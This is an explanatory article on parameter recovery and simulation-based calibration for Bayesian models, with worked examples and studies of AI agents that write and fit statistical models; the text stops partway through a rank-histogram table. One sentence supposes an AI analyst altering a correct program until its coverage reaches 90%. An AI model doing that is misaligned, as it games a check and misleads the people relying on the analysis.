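# Parameter recovery and simulation-based calibration for statistical models fitted by AI analysts

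## What is checked when an analysis is run on simulated data?

Parameter recovery and simulation-based calibration (SBC) use simulated data to test the code that states a statistical model and the algorithm that fits it. An analyst picks values for the model's unknown quantities, simulates data from them, fits the model to the simulated data as though the values were unknown, and compares the estimates with the original values. Parameter recovery checks how close the estimates are to those values. SBC repeats the process over many simulated data sets and checks whether the software reports the right amount of uncertainty.

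### A model of ten readings

A statistical model describes, in terms of probability, how data come about. Its parameters are the unknown quantities that the analysis estimates. Suppose a laboratory measures a quantity, θ, ten times with an instrument whose errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero with variance 4 (standard deviation 2). The ten readings are the data, y, and θ is the only parameter. For any proposed value of θ, the model assigns a probability to these readings, called the likelihood.

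A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a probability distribution for the parameter before anyone has seen the data. The laboratory expects θ to lie near 0 and expresses that as Normal(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Bayes's rule multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution of θ once the data are in:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) × p(θ)

For this model the posterior can be worked out on paper. Taking logarithms and dropping constants, the prior contributes −θ²/2 and the likelihood contributes −Σ(yᵢ − θ)²/8. Collecting the terms in θ², with ȳ for the average of the ten readings, leaves

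log p(θ | y) = −½ (1 + 10/4) θ² + (10/4) ȳ θ + constant

A normal distribution with mean m and precision P (one over the variance) has the log density −½Pθ² + Pmθ + constant. Matching the two expressions gives P = 1 + 10/4 = 3.5 and m = 2.5ȳ/3.5 = 0.714ȳ. The standard deviation is 1/√3.5 = 0.535. The prior contributes 1 to the precision, each reading adds 0.25, and the posterior mean lies between the average reading and zero. If the readings average 1.4, the posterior has mean 1.0, and a 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 2.05.

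### Programs, samplers and their warnings

Most models used in practice can't be solved on paper this way, so analysts use software. They write the prior and the likelihood as a probabilistic program in a language such as Stan, PyMC or NumPyro. In Stan the ten readings take two lines: `theta ~ normal(0, 1)` and `y ~ normal(theta, 2)`, where the second number in each bracket is a standard deviation. A sampler then produces random draws from the posterior, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). Each draw starts from the one before it, and values of θ appear in the chain in proportion to their posterior probability. Analysts run several chains from different starting points and discard the early draws from each. For readings that average 1.4, the remaining draws should have a mean of about 1.0 and a standard deviation of about 0.535.

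Because a chain can get stuck or wander too slowly, samplers come with diagnostics. The most widely used is R-hat, which compares the chains with one another. In the form that Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, take as their starting point, W is the average variance within a chain, V is the variance of the chain means, N is the number of draws per chain, and

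R-hat = √( [ (N − 1)/N × W + V ] / W )

If all chains cover the same distribution, V is tiny and R-hat is close to 1. Suppose the chains for the ten readings each had the correct variance, 0.286, but their means differed with a standard deviation of 0.14. R-hat would be about 1.03, which is acceptable under the old rule of thumb of 1.1 but not under the 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend. They also revised R-hat to use ranks, after showing that the older version did not detect the problem when one chain had only a third of the variance of the other three.

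Successive draws resemble each other, so 4,000 of them may carry no more information than 400 independent ones. Effective sample size is the equivalent number of independent draws. The recommended minimum is an effective sample size of 400 across four chains, which would give a sampling error of 0.535/√400, or 0.027, in the posterior mean of θ.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the algorithm behind Stan, explores parameter values by simulating a physical path in small steps. A divergence occurs where the posterior curves too sharply for the step size and the computed path breaks away from the true one. Stan's *How to Diagnose and Resolve Convergence Problems* warns that the sampler then misses parts of the posterior and returns biased estimates, so even a few divergences are unsafe to ignore when the answer has to be reliable.

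### Why a clean run can still be wrong

All of these diagnostics can come out clean while the answer is wrong. An analyst who remembers that the noise variance is 4 might type `normal(theta, 4)`. Stan treats the 4 as a standard deviation, so the program assumes a noise variance of 16. It still compiles and runs. The posterior precision drops to 1 + 10/16 = 1.625, and readings that average 1.4 yield a posterior mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.78, where the correct figures are 1.0 and 0.535. R-hat stays near 1 because the chains did converge, but to the posterior of a model the analyst did not intend. Simpson (2018), in *better check yo self wreck yo self*, a blog post announcing the SBC method, notes that R-hat checks whether a chain has converged, not whether it has converged to the correct thing.

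Sometimes the diagnostics reveal a wrong model indirectly. *Simulation-based calibration checking in model development workflow* (Modrák, 2022) describes a Stan program for counts that each come from one of two subspecies of an animal. The first version calls a function on the whole list of counts, and so assumes that they all belong to the same subspecies. It compiles, but when it is fitted to 50 simulated counts, there are nine divergences and an R-hat of 1.208, and the fit gives no information about the proportion of the two subspecies. The mistyped 4 would not trigger such warnings, because the wrong posterior is as easy to sample as the right one.

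Real data cannot show whether the analysis is correct, because the true value of θ is unknown. In the laboratory example, a posterior mean of 0.54 does not look obviously wrong beside an average of 1.4 across the ten readings, since the prior is supposed to pull the estimate towards zero and only the algebra shows how far. *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman et al., 2020) adds that a poor fit to real data is ambiguous, because the fault may lie in the computation or in the model. Good predictions do not help much either, since very different parameter values can predict nearly the same data. According to *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025), simulation is the only way to find the true amount of uncertainty except in simple special cases. The ten readings are one of those cases, which makes them useful for trying out a check.

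Simpson's post claims that running an algorithm on real data checks nothing. A reader objected in the comments that many published algorithms fail outright on real data, for instance when two observations are tied, which never happens in continuous simulated data. The objection seems right about crashes, but it doesn't apply to a program that runs and returns a plausible wrong number.

Samplers written by experts can be wrong too. In 2015 four statisticians published the Dirichlet–Laplace prior, a distribution for problems with many parameters of which most are close to zero, along with a sampler for it. The prior came into wide use, but *A note on simulation methods for the Dirichlet-Laplace prior* (Gruber, Kastner and colleagues, 2025), co-written by all four statisticians, showed that the sampler drew from the wrong distribution. Each formula was correct, but the steps were in the wrong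 order. The algorithm drew one set of auxiliary variables to match two others, then replaced those two without regard to the first set, so they no longer matched. In a test with 100 unknown means, five of them nonzero, the faulty sampler had an average squared error of 42.47, against 16.37 for the corrected one. Under another setting of the prior, the faulty version scored slightly better, 12.47 against 13.98, so a user who judged by accuracy alone could have preferred it.

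Language models now write and fit statistical models, and one working as an agent (an AI analyst) may draft the program, run the sampler and interpret the output itself. The person who relies on the result has then not written the program, and cannot check it by going back over what they meant. In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had language models write probabilistic programs from scratch and found that 15 to 47% of those that ran were statistically wrong for their data, a broader fault than a typing error. Ordinary software tests, which check whether a program runs and returns numbers of the right shape, caught none of them. There are also more analyses than statisticians could read line by line, which makes automated checks more valuable.

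### Three parts that must agree

A test on simulated data checks a simulator, a fitted program and an inference algorithm together. The simulator draws a value of θ from Normal(0, 1) and then ten readings around it. The fitted program specifies the prior and the likelihood. The inference algorithm, here the sampler, draws from the posterior. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) describe a passed check as one in which the three are "in harmony", meaning that the simulator and program describe the same process and any difference between the algorithm's draws and the program's true posterior is negligible.

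The analyst writes the model twice, once as code that generates data and once as code that fits the model to those data. Stan's *Simulation-Based Calibration*, a chapter of its user's guide, calls the duplication "a blessing and a curse". It takes more work and doubles the chance of an error, but an error in one version will usually show up as a mismatch with the other.

A failed check shows that the simulator and the program disagree, but not which one is wrong. In the example of the ten readings, suppose the simulator uses a noise standard deviation of 4 and the program uses 2. The program then reports a posterior standard deviation of 0.535, but its estimates typically miss the true θ by 0.95, and its 95% intervals contain the truth in only about 73% of simulated data sets. If the instrument's standard deviation is really 2, the simulator has the bug, and if it is 4, the program does,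 but the intervals contain the truth about 73% of the time either way.

To locate a fault, an analyst has to assume that some parts of the setup are correct. Modrák and colleagues note that developers of a new sampler commonly assume the simulator and the program are correct and test the algorithm, while users of an established sampler such as Stan's assume the algorithm and the simulator are correct and test the program. The simulator is usually the easiest part to get right. Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, presume it is correct, but concede that it may be the source of an apparent error in the fitting software. They suggest comparing the simulator's output with quantities known from theory. In the example, simulated readings should have mean 0 and variance 5 (1 from the prior plus 4 from the noise). A simulator that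 mistakenly used a noise standard deviation of 4 would give a variance of 17.

### From Geweke to simulation-based calibration

Gandy and Scott (2020), in *Unit Testing for MCMC and other Monte Carlo Methods*, credit the econometrician John Geweke with the first article on detecting errors in MCMC samplers. Geweke (2004), in *Getting it right*, notes that mistakes in algebra or code can produce reasonable but incorrect results. His check uses the fact that a Bayesian model defines a joint distribution of parameters and data, which can be sampled in two ways. The first draws θ from the prior and then the readings given θ. The second alternates between drawing readings given the current θ and using the sampler under test to draw a new θ given those readings. If the sampler is correct, both methods give the same distribution in the long run. With the mistyped program for the ten readings, the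 alternating method produces values of θ with a standard deviation of about 0.89, while the prior has a standard deviation of 1. Geweke's tests revealed errors in two published articles, and Gruber and colleagues used a variant of them to expose the error in the Dirichlet–Laplace sampler.

The method requires changing the software so that it redraws the data at every step, which Cook and colleagues point out is impossible with a closed program such as WinBUGS. The alternating route can also take a long time to settle. And a failed test doesn't show where the bug is, as *Testing MCMC code* (2014) notes.

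Cook and colleagues tested fitting software without modifying it. They drew a parameter from the prior, simulated data from it, fitted the model, and recorded the fraction of posterior draws below the true value. If the program is correct, the fractions from many repetitions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the true value is itself a draw from the posterior. In one experiment they deliberately introduced an error similar to the mistyped 4, writing 5 instead of 5², and 20 simulated data sets were enough to reveal it and point to the affected parameter.

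Their procedure also raised false alarms. The fractions are exactly evenly spread only if each is computed exactly, but a sampler estimates them from a finite number of correlated draws. Gelman published a correction in 2017. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) applied the 2006 procedure to a simple linear regression that Stan fits very accurately, and the procedure indicated serious problems that did not exist. Simpson, a co-author, recalls that the project began with similar failures on models the group knew to work.

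Talts and colleagues proposed counting how many of L independent posterior draws fall below the true value, a procedure they named simulation-based calibration. This count, or rank, is a whole number from 0 to L. If the analysis is correct, all L + 1 possible ranks are equally likely, however small L is. The textbook *Bayesian Workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on the procedure.

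## How does a parameter recovery study work?

Parameter recovery works with any method that returns an estimate, Bayesian or not. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, call it a crucial part of any analysis that relies on a model. The result depends on which parameter values the analyst picks, how many data sets they simulate and how they measure errors in the estimates.

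### Choosing true values and simulating the study

The simulated data should match the real study in size and design, because ten readings may be too few for a parameter that 1,000 readings would estimate precisely. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* describes a thorough recovery study of models of how people weigh a smaller reward now against a larger one later. The researchers took 100 parameter combinations per model from fits to real participants and used each one to simulate answers to the original study's questions 100 times, which gave 10,000 sets of answers per model and experiment. Each combination came from one participant's fit, so the simulations preserved any dependencies between the parameters.

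The range of true values matters as much as the design. Wilson and Collins show this with a simulated player who chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines that pay out with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The player keeps a value Q for each machine. After each choice, the player changes the chosen machine's Q by α(r − Q), where r is the reward and α is the learning rate. The chance of choosing a machine is proportional to exp(βQ), so a player with a high β almost always chooses the machine with the higher Q. Wilson and Collins simulated 1,000 such players, each with its own α and β, and fitted the model by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the data most probable.

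The estimates of β agreed well with the true values when β was between about 1 and 10. Outside that range, the estimates of both β and α were worse. A player with a β of 30 and one with a β of 60 make nearly the same choices, so it is hard to distinguish them from the data. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the β values of real people. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating the range of parameter values found in fits to the real data, or in earlier studies if there are no fits yet. For a new model, they recommend making the range as wide as possible.

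Some true values hide errors. Morris, White and Crowther (2017) report in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* that several good programmers have confused the variance with the standard deviation when writing simulators, as in the mistyped `normal(theta, 4)`. A test with a variance of 1 would never reveal this error, because the standard deviation would also be 1.

A random seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always yields the same data. Morris and colleagues advise setting it once, before the first data set. Code that resets it inside the loop simulates the same data set every time, so the results agree perfectly only because the data are identical.

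### Measuring the misses

Suppose the analyst simulates S data sets and the fits return estimates e₁ to e_S. Four measures of recovery are common. Each has a Monte Carlo error, which is how much it would typically change if someone reran the whole study with new random numbers. The last column gives the values for the correct program in the ten-readings example with S = 200. In the first three rows, the true θ is fixed at 2. In the last row, each simulation uses a new θ drawn from the prior, because a correlation requires the true values to vary.

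| Measure | Formula | Monte Carlo error | Ten readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | mean of (e − θ) | SD(e) / √S | −0.57 ± 0.03 |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | √(mean of (e − θ)²) | SD of (e − θ)² / (2 × RMSE × √S) | 0.73 ± 0.03 |
| Coverage, C | share of intervals that contain θ | √(C(1 − C) / S) | 75% ± 3 points |
| Truth–estimate correlation, r | covariance(θ, e) / (SD(θ) × SD(e)) | about (1 − r²) / √S | 0.85 ± 0.02 |

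Bias is the average error, and RMSE is the typical size of an error in either direction. RMSE² equals the squared bias plus the variance of the estimates. In the example, 0.57² + 0.45² ≈ 0.73².

Coverage is the measure that needs the most simulated data sets to estimate precisely. With 200 data sets and a true coverage near 95%, the Monte Carlo error is 1.5 percentage points, as *A Bayesian likely responder approach for the analysis of randomized controlled trials* (2025) calculates for its own simulations. Reducing the error to one point for a 90% interval takes 900 data sets. Few studies report these errors. When Morris and colleagues reviewed simulation studies in one volume of *Statistics in Medicine*, 93 did not mention them.

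Before computing anything, the analyst should count the fits that failed. If the software crashes on the hard data sets and the analyst drops them, the remaining results will look better than they should. Plotting the estimates also helps. Morris and colleagues describe an unbiased procedure for clinical trials whose estimates fell in two clusters, one on either side of the true value, with almost none close to it.

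### A correct Bayesian fit can miss a fixed truth

The table shows a bias of −0.57 and a coverage of 75% for a correct program. The formulas for the ten readings give a posterior mean of 0.714 times the average reading. If θ is 2, the readings average 2 over many data sets, so the posterior mean averages 1.43, which is 0.57 too low. Its standard deviation across data sets is 0.714 × 2/√10, or 0.45.

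The 90% interval extends 1.645 posterior standard deviations, or 0.88, on each side of the estimate. It contains the true value of 2 only if the estimate is at least 1.12, which happens in about 75% of data sets. When θ = 0, the estimate is not pulled away from the truth, and the same interval contains the true value 95% of the time.

| True θ | Average estimate | RMSE | Coverage of the 90% interval |
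|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 90% |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.73 | 75% |
| 3 | 2.14 | 0.97 | 52% |
| New draw from the prior each time | 0 | 0.53 | 90% |

The prior, Normal(0, 1), puts only about 5% of its probability below −2 or above 2. The intervals cover the true value too often when it is near zero and too rarely when it is far from zero, but they cover it exactly 90% of the time on average over the prior. Bayesian intervals guarantee only this average coverage, whereas confidence intervals, their non-Bayesian counterpart, guarantee 90% coverage at every fixed true value. Bürkner and colleagues explain this distinction in their account of calibration.

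The non-Bayesian estimate is the plain average of the ten readings, which has no bias, an RMSE of 0.63 and 90% coverage at any θ. The posterior mean has a smaller RMSE than the average when θ is within about 1.55 of zero, and a larger RMSE when θ is farther away.

An analyst who simulates at θ = 2, sees 75% and concludes that recovery has failed would therefore be wrong. An AI analyst that made this mistake might then alter a correct program until the number reaches 90%. An analyst can quickly check this explanation by refitting with a much wider prior. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the estimates at θ = 2 average 1.99. Drawing the true values from the prior avoids the problem, and simulation-based calibration turns that into a formal test.

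A single simulated data set would provide little evidence of whether the program is correct. When the true θ is 2, the 90% interval contains it in about 60% of data sets with the mistyped 4 and 75% with the correct program, so finding the true value inside one interval barely distinguishes the two. When the true θ is 0, the mistyped program's interval contains it practically every time.

*Assessing Model Quality*, a chapter of an online textbook on cognitive modelling, simulates an agent that picks the right-hand option with probability 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 over 30 to 240 trials. It suggests that the prior may cause estimates to drift at 30 trials. But when the true probability is 0.7, the chapter's prior moves the estimate by only about 0.01, while chance alone moves the proportion of right-hand choices by about 0.08. The chapter simulates only one data set for each combination of probability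 and trial count, which isn't enough to separate the two effects.

### What a correlation leaves out

Many recovery studies, especially in psychology, report the correlation between the true and estimated parameter values. For example, *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* assesses recovery this way and reports correlations of 0.83 to 0.99. The correlation is easy to interpret, but it misses two kinds of problem.

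The correlation between estimates and true values is unaffected by a constant error. If a program adds 1 to every estimate in the ten-readings example, the correlation stays at 0.85 while the RMSE rises from 0.53 to 1.13. The correlation doesn't reveal the mistyped 4 either. The faulty program returns 0.385 times the average reading and the correct one returns 0.714 times the same average, so their estimates have identical correlations with the truth.

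The correlation also depends on how widely the analyst spreads the true values. In the example, r² = Var(θ)/(Var(θ) + 0.4), where 0.4 is the variance of an average of ten readings. True values with a standard deviation of 0.3 give a correlation of 0.43, a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.85, and a standard deviation of 5 gives 0.99. The program and the amount of data are the same in all three cases, so an analyst can get a high correlation just by choosing widely spread true values.

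Wilson and Collins recommend plotting estimates against true values, because the plot makes a constant offset or a slope well below 1 easy to see. Reporting coverage along with the correlation is better still. *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan* reports both for a model of response times. With 100 simulated trials, the correlations range from 0.93 to 0.99, and the 95% intervals contain the true value in 93 to 95% of data sets.

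### Bug, weak data or unidentifiable parameter

Wilson and Collins say poor recovery may come from a bug in the code, which in their experience is fairly likely, or from an experiment that provides too little information. A third possible cause is a parameter that is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of the same kind of data would determine its value. Simulating a much larger sample than the real study's helps distinguish these causes.

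Four programs for the ten readings show how. The first is correct, and the second has the mistyped 4. The third mistakenly assumes that the instrument reads 1 too high. The fourth allows for an unknown offset, b, with a Normal(0, 1) prior, so it models each reading as θ + b plus noise. The simulator uses a true θ of 2 and a true offset of 0. Each cell gives the average estimate of θ, the posterior standard deviation and the coverage of the 90% interval.

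| Program | 10 readings | 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.43, 0.53, 75% | 1.99, 0.06, 90% |
| Mistyped noise | 0.77, 0.78, 60% | 1.97, 0.13, over 99% |
| Wrong fixed offset | 0.71, 0.53, 18% | 1.00, 0.06, 0% |
| Unknown offset | 0.83, 0.76, 63% | 1.00, 0.71, over 99% |

With ten readings, the three programs that perform poorly give similar estimates, all well below 2. With 1,000 readings, the correct program's estimate settles on the true value, so its earlier shortfall came from weak data and the prior. The program with the wrong fixed offset gives a wrong estimate of about 1.00 with a tiny posterior standard deviation, a pattern usually caused by a bug.

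With an unknown offset b, the estimate of θ is also 1.00, but the posterior stays wide. The data determine only the sum θ + b, and the prior splits that sum evenly between the two. The posterior standard deviation of θ therefore can't fall below 0.71, however much data there is. The sum is estimated correctly, at 2.00. In the posterior draws, θ and b have a correlation close to −1, the usual sign of two parameters trading off against each other.

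The mistyped 4 shows the limit of the method. The estimates still converge on the true values, so an analyst who checked only bias would attribute it to the small sample and miss the error. The error does show up in the coverage, which is too high because the intervals are about twice as wide as they should be.

*Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* first simulated 25,000 trials per participant to check the code, and recovered all six parameters with correlations above 0.97. With 200 trials, the number in one of its experiments, the correlation for v-ratio, its measure of how accurately people judge their own decisions, fell to 0.85, while the others stayed above 0.98. This suggests that the lower correlation for v-ratio came from limited data rather than a bug.

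Jaffré, Carrillo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, simulated 1,000 people who rate and choose between rewards, punishments and efforts. In their model, each item has a hidden value, and three slopes convert these values into ratings and two kinds of choice. Doubling every value and halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data alone cannot determine the scale. The correlations between the true and recovered slopes were 0.91, 0.57 and 0.04. The priors for the hidden values, centred on 5 and −5, probably provide some of the missing information about scale, which would explain why one slope was recovered so well.

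Jaffré and colleagues are interested in each person's average value for rewards, punishments and efforts, and do not interpret the slopes. The correlations between true and recovered values were 0.88 to 0.91 for these averages, but only 0.42 to 0.46 for the spread of a person's values across items. When they reran the study without noise, recovery of the averages and the rating slope improved markedly, but the correlations for the spread rose only to a little above 0.5. Noisy behaviour therefore explained only part of the poor recovery of the spread, and the team based its analysis of real volunteers on the averages.

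The fitting algorithm can also be at fault. An optimiser that climbs towards the most probable parameter values may stop at a local peak, so Wilson and Collins advise starting it from many random points and keeping the best result. With simulated data, the analyst can also check whether the likelihood is higher at the true values than at the estimate. If it is, the optimiser has missed the highest peak, however informative the data are. Starting the search at the true values invalidates the test, because a real analysis would not have them.

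### A recovery study of two decision models

Lüken, Heathcote and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models*, ran a recovery study on two models of quick decisions. In the diffusion decision model, also known as the drift-diffusion model, a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches the threshold for one of two responses. The main parameters are the drift rate (the average speed of gathering evidence) and the distance between the two thresholds. In the linear ballistic accumulator, the two responses race towards a threshold.

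Lüken and colleagues sampled the true parameter values from fits to 17 published experiments. For each model, they simulated 100 data sets at every combination of trial number and error rate. The main comparison was between 150 and 1,200 trials, with error rates from 0 to 50%. They ran the sampler until R-hat was below 1.1 and the effective sample size was at least 1,000 for every parameter.

The sampler passed its diagnostics, yet recovery was poor when simulated people made few errors. It was better for the diffusion model and with more trials. Threshold and drift rate trade off because someone who demands more evidence but gathers it faster produces much the same data, and errors help to separate the two. A recovery study can therefore change an experiment before anyone collects data. In this case, the team recommends tasks with error rates of 15 to 35% when trials are few and 5 to 35%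 when there are many.

### Recovery in economics

Economists run the same exercise on non-Bayesian estimators and call it Monte Carlo simulation. *Conditional-Moment Estimation and Inference in the BLP Model* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a standard model of consumer demand, with true parameter values of 1 and −1. For the parameter with a true value of 1, one of the new estimators had a bias of −0.006 and an RMSE of 0.076. An established method, even with ideal inputs that no real analyst would have, had a bias of 2.46 and an RMSE of 3.8, and at least one of its estimates reached 10.

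The tests built on the two methods rejected the null hypothesis in 4% and 20% of data sets. If the null hypothesis was the true value, the matching intervals cover that value 96% and 80% of the time. All the reported rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 simulated data sets. With that many, a rate near 5% has a Monte Carlo error of about three percentage points. The gap between 4% and 20% is far larger than that, but the gap between the two new estimators, at 4% and 6%, is too small to rank them.

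A method can produce good estimates but unreliable intervals. *Limited-Information Estimation of Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2026) estimates four parameters of household behaviour. The estimates had modest bias and spread, but for three of the four parameters, intervals calculated from a formula contained the true value far too rarely. Intervals from the bootstrap, which repeats the estimation on many artificial samples, contained it at close to the intended rate.

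According to *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (2025), AI agents in economics run established estimators and report their diagnostics, while economists choose the estimator. A published simulation study is then evidence that the method works, but it does not show that an agent's code applies the method correctly.

### Recovery when language models write the model

Researchers have begun to score AI analysts on parameter recovery. In *A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling*, Tewari and Kimko (2026) had a team of AI agents write code to estimate how a drug moves through the body. Each simulated patient received one injection, and five parameters governed the drug's absorption, distribution and clearance. The agents wrote a new fitting script for each of 100 patients in about six hours. No script crashed, and 78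 recovered all five parameters to within 5% of their true values.

Tewari and Kimko attribute the other 22 to identifiability. When the drug is absorbed slowly, the data determine the absorption rate and the volume of the central compartment poorly, although the agents recovered the product of the two accurately. This explanation seems only partly right. On the 20 hardest profiles, the agent team recovered every parameter to within 10% in 14 cases, while a single coding assistant running the same language model did so in 4. If the data had contained no information about these parameters, a better search could not have found them 14 times. Some of the failures must therefore come from the fitting, and Tewari and Kimko list an optimiser stuck at a false solution as one type of failure.

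The design also provided plenty of data, with hourly measurements for 14 days. A second benchmark was closer to a real trial, with 15 time points and 10% noise in each profile. On the hardest type of model in that benchmark, the agent team's median error for the drug-effect parameters was 14.1%.

The choice of summary statistic also made a large difference in that benchmark. When one open-weight model wrote the code, the median parameter error was 9.0% but the mean was 2,465%, because a single estimate was wrong by a factor of about 1,400.

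Psychologists have also let language models invent the model itself. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) compared their system, DisCo, with an earlier one, GeCCo. In GeCCo, the language model can also rewrite the code that computes the likelihood. On each of three tasks, two of GeCCo's five runs ended in an invalid model. Some of these models used a participant's choice to predict that same choice, and others computed the likelihood wrongly, for example with choice probabilities that did not add up to 1. Writing a simulator would immediately expose the first fault, because a model that needs the choice as an input cannot generate it.

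DisCo computes the likelihood with fixed code and looks for redundant parameters by checking whether the fitted values correlate across participants. This is weaker evidence than a recovery study, because two traits may be correlated in real people. In simulated data, the analyst can make the true values independent, so any correlation among the estimates comes from the model or the design. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) uses both a recovery study and a correlation check for a model of how people learn sequences. It recovers parameters from data simulated at each participant's fitted values, and reports correlations among the fitted parameters no larger than about 0.25.

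A related exercise, model recovery, tests whether the analysis identifies which of several candidate models generated the data. When Wilson and Collins simulated noisy players, the most complex of their five slot-machine models was the best fit to its own data only 30% of the time. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026), GeCCo used Anthropic's Sonnet 4 to write candidate models, and the system then had to identify which of three theories had produced the simulated behaviour. It could identify more than one of the theories but repeatedly had trouble with RULEX.

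## How does simulation-based calibration work?

When the true values come from the prior, a correct program's intervals have the right coverage at every width. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests all the widths together by checking where the true value ranks among the posterior draws.

### Why every rank is equally likely

The simulator draws a true value, written θ̃, from the prior and then draws the data y given that value. The definition of conditional probability allows the probability of any such pair to be written in two ways:

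p(θ̃) × p(y | θ̃) = p(y) × p(θ̃ | y)

The left side follows the simulator's order, with the true value first and the data second. The right side starts with the data, followed by a value of θ from the posterior for those data. Because the two sides are equal, the true value behind a simulated data set is a draw from that data set's posterior. In the ten-readings example, the true values behind all the simulated data sets that average 1.4 have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.535, the same as the posterior.

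A correct sampler adds L more draws from the same posterior. That makes L + 1 independent draws from one distribution, and the true value is as likely as any other to be the smallest, the largest or anything in between. The rank is the number of sampler draws below the true value, so

Pr(rank = r) = 1/(L + 1) for r = 0, 1, …, L

With nine draws, each rank from 0 to 9 has a probability of 10%. This is true for each data set separately, and therefore for all of them together. The argument doesn't depend on the normal distribution or on the amount of data, but it requires a prior that a computer can draw from. This rules out improper priors, such as one spread evenly over all real numbers.

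Uniform ranks also guarantee correct coverage. With 99 draws, the interval from the fifth smallest to the fifth largest contains the true value whenever the rank is between 5 and 94. Those are 90 of the 100 possible ranks, so the interval has 90% coverage.

### The algorithm, with one rank by hand

For one parameter, the procedure is:

1. Draw a true value θ̃ from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set y from the likelihood at θ̃.
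3. Fit the program to y and obtain L independent posterior draws.
4. Count the draws below θ̃. The count is the rank.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for S data sets, with a new θ̃ each time.
6. Check whether the S ranks are spread evenly from 0 to L.

Suppose the simulator draws θ̃ = 0.62 from Normal(0, 1) and then the readings 3.1, −0.4, 2.2, 0.9, 4.6, 1.7, −1.8, 2.5, 0.3 and 0.9. They average 1.4, so the posterior has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.535. With L = 9, the sampler might return 1.31, 0.48, 0.97, 1.74, 0.55, 1.12, 0.21, 0.86 and 1.43. Three of these (0.48, 0.55 and 0.21) are below 0.62, so the rank of θ̃ is 3.

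A single rank cannot show whether the program is correct, because a correct program produces every rank equally often. Each fit yields one rank per parameter, and the analyst examines each parameter's ranks separately. The analyst can also rank quantities computed from the parameters and the data in the same way.

### Why ranks replaced quantiles

Cook and colleagues converted each fraction of draws below the true value to the matching point on a standard normal curve, squared it and added up the squares. Without squaring, the positive and negative values would cancel out when a faulty program pushes the fractions towards both 0 and 1. If the fractions are exact and the program is correct, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with S degrees of freedom.

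The trouble comes from fractions of exactly 0 or 1, which correspond to minus and plus infinity on the normal curve. A correct sampler with L independent draws produces one of them with probability 2/(L + 1), which is one data set in five with nine draws. Cook and colleagues took 5,000 draws for each of 20 data sets in their first example, so the chance of any infinite value across the 20 is below 1% per parameter. Ranks of 0 and L don't cause this problem, because the analyst only counts them.

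### Correlated draws and ties

The proof assumes independent draws. MCMC draws are correlated, so they cluster, and the true value falls outside the cluster too often. If all nine draws were identical, the true value's rank could only be 0 or 9. Milder correlation produces spikes at both ends of the range of ranks, even when the sampler's code is correct.

Talts and colleagues handle autocorrelation between draws by thinning, which means keeping only every k-th draw. If a chain of 4,000 draws has an effective sample size of 400, the analyst keeps every tenth. If the effective sample size is below L, the number of draws needed to compute each rank, the analyst first runs the chain for longer. *Simulation Based Calibration for Bayesian models* (2026), the manual for the SBC R package, which automates the check, advises keeping every sixth to tenth draw for a well-tuned Stan fit. It recommends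 thinning only for the ranks, because R-hat and the posterior summaries are more precise with all the draws.

Thinning depends on a good estimate of the effective sample size, and a slow chain can make that estimate far too high. *Unit Testing for MCMC and other Monte Carlo Methods* includes experiments on a model whose data are the sum of two unknowns plus a little noise. The data determine the sum well but not the two separate values, so a sampler that updates one unknown at a time moves very slowly. With the effective sample size estimated from 100 initial steps, SBC rejected the correctly coded sampler in every run.

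That is a false alarm for a programmer looking for a coding error, but it is useful to an analyst who planned to use those draws, because they don't represent the posterior. Talts and colleagues regard spikes that remain after thinning as strong evidence that the chain is not exploring the posterior adequately.

SBC also needs a rule for ties. If a parameter can only be 0 or 1, many draws will equal the true value, and counting only the draws strictly below it gives uneven ranks even for a correct program. Modrák and colleagues add to this count a random whole number between 0 and the number of tied draws. If the true value is 1 and the nine draws are three zeros and six ones, the rank is 3 plus a random whole number from 0 to 6. This makes SBC usable for discrete parameters, which the 2018 version could not handle.

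### Reading a rank histogram

Suppose an analyst simulates 1,000 data sets from the ten-readings model, takes 999 independent draws for each and sorts the ranks into five bins. The table shows roughly how many ranks to expect in each bin for four programs.

| Program | 0–199 | 200–399 | 400–599 | 600–799 | 800–999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Too narrow: noise SD is 4 in the simulator, 2 in the program | 317 | 126 | 114 | 126 | 317 |
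| Too wide: mistyped `normal(theta, 4)` | 159 | 223 | 236 | 223 | 159 |
| Biased low: program assumes the instrument reads 1 too high | 15 | 41 | 83 | 171 | 690 |

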